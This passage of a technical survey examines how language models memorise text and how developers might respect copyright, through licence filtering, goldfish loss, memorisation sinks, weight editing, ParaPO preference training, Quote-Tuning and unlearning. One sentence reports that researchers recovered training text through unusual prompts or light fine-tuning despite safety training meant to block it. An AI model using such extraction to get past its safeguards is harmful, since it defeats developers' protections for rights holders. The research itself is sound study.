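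To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, the classifiers could hardly ever identify the employer until just before the text stated it, when they almost always could. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details together instead of to the person. In a model trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly near the start, before the text had stated any of them.

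A model can sometimes answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, although each person still had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved the answers about people who had just one. The 9.7% figure therefore underestimates the chance that a model can answer questions about a fact that appears once in a large and varied collection.

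This experiment shows that a model can memorize the wording of a fact without being able to use the fact. It doesn't show that a model can learn a fact without memorizing the wording, because the models trained on varied biographies memorized those too. Hubble's larger paraphrase model learned many biographical details without seeing identical copies, which is better evidence that a model doesn't need a fixed wording to learn a fact. Both experiments used plain statements of fact, so neither tested whether a model can learn from creative prose without memorizing it.

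### Removing recitation from a finished model

If a model stored exact wording in a separate part of its weights, a developer could delete that part and leave the rest. Huang and colleagues doubted that models store wording separately. They continued training Pythia models with 100 new passages inserted at chosen intervals, and did the same with versions of those passages whose tokens had been shuffled. The models generally memorised the originals better than the shuffled versions. Later checkpoints, which were better at language in general, memorised longer stretches.

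Researchers replaced some of a model's internal activations for a prompt with activations from unrelated text. Some tokens of a memorised passage changed, but the model still produced others, apparently through its ordinary ability to continue a sentence. This suggests that recitation relies on general language skill, and that removing the model's ability to recite would damage the model.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had more success than that view would predict. Their method uses loss curvature, which describes how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. Each memorised passage is very sensitive to shifts in a few directions, but those directions differ between passages, so they look flat when averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many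 texts share still show high curvature after averaging.

The team estimated these averages for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. In three of its later layers, they kept the most curved directions, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the flatter ones.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite memorised web text exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
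| Finish memorised historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Solve arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Answer quiz questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Answer quiz questions with a source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluate logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit removed most exact recitation and left reasoning almost untouched, but it made arithmetic worse. In a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the original model had memorised its sums or calculated them with narrowly used parts of the weights.

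Facts about well-known things survived the edit much better than facts about obscure ones. The model could still name most countries' largest cities and most bands' lead singers, but its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The ordering by frequency is approximate because it comes from a related model with different training data. Still, the pattern fits the long-tail argument: a fact that few texts mention uses directions that few texts share, and the edit removes those directions along with the wording.

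The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A rival method, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. With this method, the model kept 98% of its score on quiz questions answered from memory, but it still recited 60% of the quotations exactly. The quotations were unlike the method's examples. The model also lost more than half its score on another test of facts, and it often produced nonsense when given a memorised prompt.

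Exact matching slightly overstates the success of these results. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continued Rowling's sentence. This no longer counts as an exact recitation, but few readers would notice the difference. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have permanently erased anything, and expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

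### Where the wording sits

Later studies also reduced recitation by changing other parts of the model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Disabling 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads cut the number of passages it recited after a 32-token prompt from 5,540 to 473, and slightly improved its predictions on the benchmark used to choose the heads.

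When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark to select attention heads, they got a different set, and removing those also cut recitation substantially. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the model's heads. Disabling the same number of heads at random also reduced recitation, but ruined the model's general performance. They didn't test whether the pruned models still knew facts, so their result shows only that wording can be separated from general language ability.

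Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked memorization as Pythia models trained. By step 10,000, about when its grammar scores first levelled off, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually recite. A developer therefore couldn't stop training early to get a model that had learned grammar without also learning much of the wording of those passages.

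Eichin and colleagues also stopped the finished models from reproducing these passages by changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. Merullo and colleagues had edited late layers of a different model. The two results are compatible, but they don't point developers to the same layers.

Narrower edits can target passages that a developer already knows about. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, made at most five small changes to OLMo 7B's neurons for each passage. The original model reproduced 634 passages exactly or nearly so. After the edits, 24.45% of them still came out in at least one of 21 attempts. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to suppress a passage after a given prompt, not to remove the underlying information.

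### Which pairs come apart

Patterns and wording are the easiest to separate. The curvature edit kept 95% to 106% of the model's performance on logical reasoning but only 3% to 16% of its exact recitation. Huang and colleagues were probably right that recitation draws on general language skill, but that skill doesn't depend on recitation.

**Patterns and facts** can also be separated fairly well. After the edit, the model could still find an answer in a source it was given, though it could no longer recall many answers from memory. A model that reads well but remembers facts poorly could look them up, but only with access to the sources.

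Separating facts from wording matters most for copyright, and the evidence on whether a model can do it is mixed. A model can learn a fact from many paraphrases, and it can also reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact it contains. But when researchers remove wording from a trained model, the model tends to lose rare facts too. It seems easier to separate the two by varying the training text than by removing wording after training.

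### The bridge and the flour bin

A model that has learned about the Calder Street bridge only from the invented news report may complete the report but fail to answer a question about it. Judging by the birth dates, it would probably do better when asked when the bridge closed than when asked how long the repairs will take, because the day comes straight after the bridge's name. Several reports with different wording and order would help with both questions.

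Editing the finished model is a worse option here. The curvature edit tends to destroy rare facts, such as the closure of one local bridge. Copyright does not protect that fact, and the specification is meant to preserve it. The developer would lose it in order to remove 23 words that hardly need protection.

The passage from the novel, in which Ida keeps her husband's letters in the flour bin and compares grief to weevils, is a harder case. The general pattern is describing grief in household terms. The results on reasoning suggest that a model could keep such a pattern without keeping the sentence itself, but nobody has yet tested this for literary technique.

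But Ida's keeping letters in the flour bin is a specific fact, not a general pattern or an exact wording. A model would learn it much as it learns where an invented person works. Plot summaries would restate it in different words and orders, which is how Allen-Zhu and Li made facts easiest to use. A method that keeps facts and discards wording would therefore keep the flour bin, even though it counts as expression.

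Most research on removing memorised text doesn't address this. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) mainly targets verbatim reproduction and leaves the memorisation of paraphrases and ideas to other work. An edit strong enough to remove rare facts might remove the flour bin, but it would probably remove the Calder Street bridge too. The law treats the two details differently because a novelist invented one and inspectors found the other. None of these experiments found a corresponding difference in the weights, so the developer has to label which texts are fiction before training begins.

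## Building the rule into pretraining

Once a developer has labelled its training texts, it can act on the labels before or during pretraining. It can leave a text out, rewrite it, stop the model from learning some of the words, or steer memorised wording into a part of the network that the developer later deletes. The labels are needed because a text's copyright status depends on who wrote it, when, and on what terms people may use it, and most training methods don't use this information unless someone supplies a label.

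### Leaving protected works out

The most direct rule for a protected work is not to train on it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can perform under this rule. Their eight-terabyte collection contains only public-domain text and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Its 30 sources include research papers, court opinions, patents, program code, Wikipedia and books published before 1929.

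They trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length, such as Llama 1 7B, on more than half the benchmarks. It was strong on code and academic knowledge but weak on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports help with HellaSwag, but few of them are openly licensed. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 times as much text, did better on most tests. He and colleagues report that their much smaller TinyComma, which uses the same collection, leads open models of its size.

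Openly licensed text is scarce, so Kandpal's team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025) increases the supply by adding synthetic text from permissively licensed models, and models trained on its 211-billion-token dataset outperformed those trained on other permissive datasets. Kandpal's team rejected synthetic text because it is unclear whether a developer may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Languages other than English have less open text. *The German Commons* (2025), for example, gathered 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German.

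Developers also disagree about which licences are open enough. *The Common Pile* accepts "share-alike" licences, which require people to release adaptations on the same terms. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch project, warns that such terms could be unwelcome for a commercial model. It also excludes licences that forbid adaptations, arguing that training may adapt a text by changing the model's weights.

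A licence label can also be false because of "licence laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues dropped several sources for this reason but admit that some cases may remain. They also point out that a public-domain government report can quote a book still in copyright.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured how a licence filter on fine-tuning data affected accuracy. A model fine-tuned on 1,431 permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than one fine-tuned on all 2,657. The smaller number of articles could account for the whole difference.

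Exclusion follows legal status more closely than any other method here, and it is the only one that avoids making a training copy. But it discards a text's ideas along with its wording. A local newspaper's report of the Calder Street closure would normally be left out, although nearly everything in it is free to use. The model would learn fiction mostly from old novels. *The Common Pile*'s cleaning step also removes licence statements as repetitive clutter, though a programmer may need their exact wording.

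A looser filter removes only websites whose owners have opted out. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used one for Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, described in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They excluded every website that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They treated sites that expressed no preference as usable, so a good deal of protected text presumably remained.

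### Keeping the facts and discarding the text

Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025), in *Project Alexandria*, propose replacing scholarly papers with structured records of their contents, called Knowledge Units. A language model reads a paper in passages of roughly 200 to 500 tokens. It is instructed to extract the things each passage discusses, their attributes and the relations between them, without copying the wording. For long papers, it also receives the previous ten Units so that it keeps using the same names. A Unit for the bridge report might read: "Calder Street bridge; closed by: county; day: Tuesday; cause: cracks in two steel girders; repair time: about six weeks."

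German law allows people to copy a work temporarily to analyse it, provided they delete the copy afterwards. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that the resulting Unit may then circulate because it contains only facts. For the United States, they combine section 102(b) with fair use, relying on decisions that allowed libraries and Google to scan whole books for search and analysis. They avoid ordinary paraphrase because it may stay too close to the structure and style of the original.

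The first step fits the Munich ruling against OpenAI, which distinguished extracting information from retaining the text. The second is less secure because Units follow a paper passage by passage, so a full set may preserve the author's selection and arrangement of material, which *Feist* says can be original. The American argument also assumes that Units don't compete with the papers. After *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a company that used Units to build a rival to the publisher's product would be in a weaker position.

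To test how much information the Units preserve, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro write multiple-choice questions about 4,000 abstracts and 200 full papers. Models then answered the questions with no text, with the original text, or with only the Units. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of the original text's benefit that the Units kept.

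| Source | No text | Original | Knowledge Units | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics abstracts | 34.2% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 96% |
| Computer science abstracts | 58.6% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 91% |
| Full physics papers | 49.5% | 90.7% | 83.5% | 83% |
| Full medical papers | 47.0% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 74% |

The project's headline figure is that Units preserve about 95% of factual knowledge. This figure compares scores directly, so it includes credit for questions the model could answer without reading anything. The loss on full papers also varied by model, and Mistral Small kept 91% of the benefit on full medical papers.

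On average, Gemini's Units shared fewer than 1% of their five-word sequences with the abstracts. When the team asked a stronger model to rebuild the abstracts from the Units, overlap rose to 2.2% for Gemini's Units but to 14.2% for those made by Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of extracting model matters.

These tests put the Units in a model's prompt, so they don't show what a model would learn from Units in pretraining. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, models often could not use facts they had seen in only one form, so a developer might need several differently ordered versions of each Unit. Schuhmann and colleagues also concede that proofs and laboratory procedures convert badly into Units, and that the extracting model may invent facts.

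Knowledge Units discard a text's wording and keep its content, so they suit only texts whose content can be freely shared. Schuhmann and colleagues note that German law may protect the content of a complex fictional narrative as well as its wording. A Unit for the novel would record the flour bin and Ida's reason for choosing it, which is most of what the novelist invented. A Unit for the medical letter would read "Mr Hollis; diagnosis: type 1 diabetes", which keeps the harmful part of the letter.

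### Goldfish loss

A developer can also train on the original text but leave gaps in what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, do this by changing the loss, the score that training tries to reduce. The model still reads every token. At about one position in $k$, however, the training program ignores whether the model predicted the next token correctly:

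$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens included in the loss. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each ignored token without having been trained to predict it there, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

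If $k$ is 4, a 50-token passage has about 12 untrained tokens. If the model predicts the other 38 with certainty and each untrained one with probability 0.5, it recites the passage with probability $0.5^{12}$, or about once in 4,000 tries. If general knowledge lets it predict each untrained token with probability 0.9, it recites the passage with probability $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. The model is therefore more likely to reproduce predictable phrases than distinctive ones. This loosely resembles the merger doctrine in copyright law, which withholds protection from expression when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

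The gaps have to fall in the same places in every copy of a passage. If the program chose them afresh for each copy, the model would eventually learn every token from one copy or another. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 tokens before each position to decide whether to put a gap there, so identical text always has the same gaps.

The first experiment trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles to force memorisation. With ordinary training the model reproduced 84 of them exactly, and with $k=4$ it reproduced none. In a more realistic test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With $k$ at 3 or 4, its scores for reproducing those passages mostly overlapped with those of a model that had never been trained on them. Benchmark results barely changed.

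At $k=4$, the method needs 26.7 billion tokens of training text to get as many scored predictions as ordinary training gets from 20 billion. Hans and colleagues also don't guarantee that it stops a model from reproducing its training text. A search that tracked 30 candidate continuations recovered more of that text than ordinary generation did, especially at larger values of $k$.

The goldfish model can also still paraphrase its training text. Its continuations of the Wikipedia articles scored 75% on a measure of similarity in meaning, against 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had not seen the articles. This is welcome for an encyclopedia, but it means the model may still reproduce the novel's flour bin in other words.

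Facts also contain words that are hard to guess, and goldfish loss leaves gaps in all text, free or protected. If "Tuesday" falls in a gap, the model won't learn from that report when the bridge closed. A second report with different words before "Tuesday" would probably teach it, since the gaps would fall elsewhere. A fact with only one source has no such backup, and neither does the software licence, because its wording has to be exact.

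A related method weights tokens differently instead of dropping any. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives less weight to common words that carry little information. This looks partly backwards for copyright, because a rare word like "weevils" would count for more than a common one like "the".

### Fifteen trillion tokens with gaps

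Apertus is the largest test of goldfish loss so far. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained both models on 15 trillion tokens. They used much sparser gaps ($k=50$), which excluded only about 2% of the tokens, or 0.3 trillion, from the loss. In smaller comparison runs, the 8-billion-parameter goldfish model did better than its ordinary counterpart on nearly every benchmark, but results at 1 and 3 billion parameters were mixed.

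To measure memorisation, the team inserted Project Gutenberg passages into the training data, repeating them up to 128 times. They then gave each model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the next 500 tokens of the original. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the 70B model with 500-token openings, under both greedy decoding and sampling. COPYBENCH also uses this overlap score.

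| Times seen in training | ROUGE-L, greedy | ROUGE-L, sampled | Longest exact run, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 1.0% of passage |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 1.3% |

Repetition made almost no difference, but goldfish loss may not be the only reason. The team did not train a 70B model with the ordinary loss for comparison. The copies were also spread thinly, at most about one every 23 billion tokens, and none appeared in the last 3 trillion. The Hubble experiments showed that dilution and early placement reduce memorisation by themselves.

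*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary and goldfish training at a smaller scale. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while its goldfish counterpart stayed below 0.4. This is strong evidence that sparse gaps prevent long recitations, but they do less to prevent short ones. At $k=50$, about 36% of 50-token passages contain no gap, compared with about 1 in 24,000 passages of 500 tokens. A specification that forbids 50-token matches would need a smaller $k$.

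The main failures came from slightly different copies of the same text. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all were from much-copied works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Apertus places each gap according to the preceding 50 tokens, so a different line break or split word moves the gaps, and the model learns from one copy what was withheld in another. These works are free to recite, so the errors did no legal harm, but the model could learn to recite a current bestseller with many pirated copies in the same way.

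Hernández-Cano and colleagues give several reasons for applying the rule during pretraining. Other researchers have used unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning to recover training text from models whose later safety training was supposed to prevent it. Output filters leave the text in the weights, and unlearning requires the developer to know which passages to remove. These reasons are stronger for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can undo later safeguards.

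### Memorising in removable parts

Goldfish loss is meant to prevent memorisation. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, instead allow it in neurons that they can delete afterwards. They first tried letting repeated texts change only one set of neurons and all other texts only another. The model learned language less well because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated texts. Deleting the memorising neurons then made the model even worse, since the other neurons had come to depend on them.

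Their solution keeps most neurons active for every text. In the small-scale version, 70% of neurons were shared in this way and 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each text has an identification number that switches on the same sinks whenever the text appears. Training on other texts tends to overwrite a text's exact wording in the shared neurons, but its sinks stay off during much of that training. The wording therefore builds up in the sinks, while patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. After training, the developer deletes the pool.

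The largest test used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of web text mixed with repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between how well the models predicted repeated stories and new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, and better than models that had seen each story only once, so they kept something general that they had learned from repetition.

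The method closed only half the gap, and the models are tiny by current standards. Ghosal and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and left deliberate extraction to later work. The method also needs every copy of a text to carry the same number. It tolerated errors in 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%, so near-duplicates are a problem here too.

Sinks separate what is peculiar to one text from what many texts share. The software licence and the novel would both end up in the sinks, and so might a fact that only one newspaper reported. Deletion is a separate step, which gives the developer a choice that goldfish loss doesn't offer. Ghosal and colleagues suggest numbering texts by topic or source instead of individually. A developer could extend that to legal classes, with one pool for novels and another for licences, and delete only the pool for novels.

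### A different rule for each label

None of these training methods detects legal status, but each can use a label that records it. Hans and colleagues suggest limiting goldfish loss to high-risk sources, though they applied it to all the training text in their experiments. A developer could leave one in 3 tokens out of the loss for novels ($k = 3$), one in 50 for news ($k = 50$) and none for licence texts.

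*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a label-dependent rule. Its method, SLUNG, uses a classifier to mark risky passages. These passages stay in the model's input, but training either ignores the model's predictions of them or penalises it for predicting them well. The model is trained as usual on safe text that follows a risky passage, which encourages it to understand that passage.

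In their main experiment, on toxic language, they continued training OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit threads containing toxic comments. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxicity better, and produced less of it, than a model trained normally on the same threads. The penalising version was riskier because it made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts.

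Wang and colleagues used documents about invented entities as a stand-in for copyrighted material and marked the entities' names as risky. The trained models could answer questions about the entities while avoiding their names. This shows that labels can let a model learn about something without learning to say a particular word. But a name is a much easier target than a novelist's prose. If a developer marked every token of a novel, no safe text would follow for the model to learn from. The developer would have to add some, such as a critic's discussion after each chapter, and nobody has reported trying that.

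The sample texts would then get different treatment in the same training run.

| Sample text | Treatment in pretraining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Ordinary training on several independent reports, or Knowledge Units | A fact with one source may be hard to use |
| Novel passage | Leave out, or license it and use goldfish loss with frequent gaps | Goldfish loss lets distinctive details through in other words |
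| Software licence | Ordinary training on the correct version | Other versions may get mixed in |
| Medical letter | Leave out | The diagnosis may appear in someone else's messages |

A single label for a whole document is often too coarse. A book review can quote a novel, and a source code file usually opens with a licence. If the review counts as news, its quotation gets the sparse gaps meant for news, and the model can learn words from it that the gaps in the novel hid. Each passage therefore needs the same label wherever it appears, which means searching the whole training set for copies, including inexact ones.

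## Training the rule in after pretraining, and enforcing it on outputs

Labels applied before pretraining miss some copies of a text, and most models now in use were trained without them. After pretraining, a developer can still train the model further to change how it answers, edit its weights to suppress particular passages, or filter its answers before users see them. These methods cost far less than pretraining again and usually start from a written description of how the model should behave.

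### The written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec has covered copyright since its first draft in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes that draft's rule that the model must "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while still trying to help the user. The draft's two examples were requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the same rule, next to one on protecting people's privacy, among the February 2025 version's platform-level rules, which developers and users can't override.

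OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its aims. Drawing the line at copyright suits that aim because it follows what courts enforce. The aim gives OpenAI less reason to protect things that authors care about but copyright doesn't cover, such as style.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority largely unchanged. The rules with the most authority now put more emphasis on not exposing private information and not "violating applicable laws", which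 is relevant to both the medical letter and the novel.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The copyright examples from 2024 had the same weakness. A request for a song's full lyrics is easy to judge, but a request for a detailed summary of every chapter of a novel is much harder. Neither "respect creators" nor "obey the law" specifies how much detail the model may give.

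According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec consists of principles and rules of action. An approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgement, including whether a quotation is short enough to be fair.

Neither kind of document changes a model until someone trains on it. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by the German trade site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

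### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage to the passage itself. Their method, Paraphrase Preference Optimization, has three steps.

1. *Find memorised text.* The team gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely.
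2. *Paraphrase it.* A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reworded each passage while keeping its meaning.
3. *Train on the pairs.* The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that takes two texts and trains a model to favour one of them.

For an original passage $x$ and its paraphrase $y$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

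Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in that probability.

At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the paraphrase ten times as likely and the original one-thousandth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.34. The loss depends only on the relative change, so training can also reduce it by making both texts less likely, as long as the original's probability falls by a larger factor.

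The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. For web text and books, the testers supplied the opening of a passage and counted it as reproduced if the model's continuation scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. The creative-writing column gives the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words) in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. For quotations, the testers named a public-domain book or poem and asked the model for its text.

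| Version | Web text | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 58.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 52.5 |
| ParaPO on randomly chosen passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| ParaPO on memorised passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

ParaPO cut the reproduction of books by about 90%, although it trained the model on web passages and none of the test passages. It also nearly eliminated the model's ability to quote works that anyone may copy, because the model had learned to avoid memorised wording regardless of who owned it. Qwen 2.5 7B kept more of this ability, which fell from 31.0% to 12.5%, but it had recited few of the test books before ParaPO.

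The results for randomly chosen passages suggest that the model's cue was whether a text had been memorised. Copyright status played no part in choosing the pairs. Chen and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble learning to favour one of two texts unless it has memorised only one of them. In 10,000 web documents that they had kept out of training, the text that was most predictable to the original model tended to lose the most probability.

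The choice of passages may even have taught the model to reword licences. Much of the web text that models recite most readily consists of software licences, religious texts and website boilerplate. A developer who selects training pairs by how well the model recites them will probably teach it to reword some texts that users need word for word.

Paraphrase is the wrong training target for fiction. A faithful rewording of the sentence about Ida would keep the letters, the flour bin and the comparison of grief with weevils. ParaPO would reward the model for preferring that rewording, even though it takes most of what copyright protects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly address the copying of events, characters or style.

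Short extracts also survive. In stories by one instruction-tuned model, ParaPO cut the share of 11-grams found in the Pile from 19.8% to 7.3%, but the share of 5-grams only fell from 98.5% to 98.2%. Little change was possible for 5-grams because nearly all five-word runs are ordinary English. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model still begins a memorised passage and diverges after reproducing a fair amount of it. A specification that follows *Infopaq*, where the extract was 11 words long, would need the model to diverge sooner.

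### A switch for copying

A second version of ParaPO tries to preserve legitimate quotation by adding a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before a conversation. The team randomly attached one of two prompts to each training pair. Under "Copying: No", the model learned to prefer the paraphrase to the original, and the team reversed this preference for "Copying: Yes". They also mixed in general preference data so that the model would remain a competent assistant.

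They tested this on Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to follow instructions. The figures are again percentages.

| Version | Web text | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Instruction not to copy, without ParaPO | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| ParaPO with the switch at "No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
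| ParaPO with the switch at "Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

The model kept almost all its quotations when copying was allowed, and it reproduced less than half as much web text as before when copying was forbidden. A plain instruction not to copy reduced copying of web text by much less, and the model still lost more than a third of its quotations.

Forbidding copying also made the model less useful. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model answers open-ended requests, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. Without the general preference data, the score fell to 5.2, although that version reproduced almost no web text.

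In the first row of the table, ordinary instruction training had already cut Llama's book score from about 16% to 1.2%, with no loss of quotations. Part of that drop may be because the book test gives the model a passage to continue, and an assistant may comment on the passage instead. A low score is therefore weak evidence about what the assistant will do when a user asks for the next page.

The switch covers a whole conversation, but a copyright rule has to distinguish between texts within the same conversation. A student might ask for a poem by Keats and then for one by a living poet. If the switch is set to "Yes", the model may recite both, and if it is set to "No", the model will probably fail to recite Keats. The developer could have a separate program look up each requested work and set the switch for it, but then the program, rather than the model, would be applying the legal rule.

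### Training a model to quote

The same kind of training can push a model the other way. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, wanted models to quote reliable sources word for word, so that readers could check their answers easily. Their method, Quote-Tuning, takes several answers from the model to the same question and scores each by how much of it appears in a trusted collection $C$:

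$$\mathrm{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character runs in } x}$$

The method then pairs model-written answers of similar length in which one quotes clearly more than the other from a trusted collection, Wikipedia, and uses DPO to train the model to favour the answer that quotes more. Because the model wrote both answers, the quotations fit the question, which text pasted in from outside might not.

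The team trained Llama 2 7B Chat on questions people typed into Google. Its average score on new questions of that kind rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, and its answers matched the reference answers slightly better. Prompting the model to rely on Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%. The improvement carried over to questions from a Reddit forum, where the score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%.

In one example, the original model said LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, but gave a number of championships instead of awards. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, largely in Wikipedia's words.

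Unlike ParaPO, Quote-Tuning uses a specified collection of texts that the model should quote. Zhang and colleagues stress that the collection must contain reliable, low-risk text. A developer could fill it with statutes, licences and old poems. A developer could also use the same lookup to check answers against a collection of protected novels and lower the score of any answer that quoted them.

However, the score penalises small errors too little for texts that have to be exact. The invented licence reads: "You may copy, change and share this program, provided that every copy carries this notice in full." If a model changed "may" to "must", it would turn a permission into a duty, but 67 of the sentence's 75 runs would still match, for a score of 89%. For licences, a developer would have to reward only a complete match.

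### Unlearning chosen books

Unlearning, further training meant to remove chosen content, also works from a list. Chen and colleagues compared ParaPO with two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the chosen text, so each step makes that text less probable. Negative preference optimisation resembles DPO but uses only the rejected text, which makes training more stable.

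In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods cut the reproduction of books from 15.6% to 0.4% and 0.0%. Reproduction of web text fell only from 33.4% to about 28%, and copying in creative writing hardly changed. The comparison on books favors unlearning, because its training used the same dataset as the test, while ParaPO's training included none of those passages.

Unlearning fits a legal specification better than ParaPO in one way. The developer chooses which texts to remove, so the list can follow copyright status and leave out Keats and the software licence. ParaPO has a broader effect but can't make that distinction. The effects of unlearning weren't entirely limited to the listed texts, though. Llama's quotation score fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, while Qwen's fell by only half a point.

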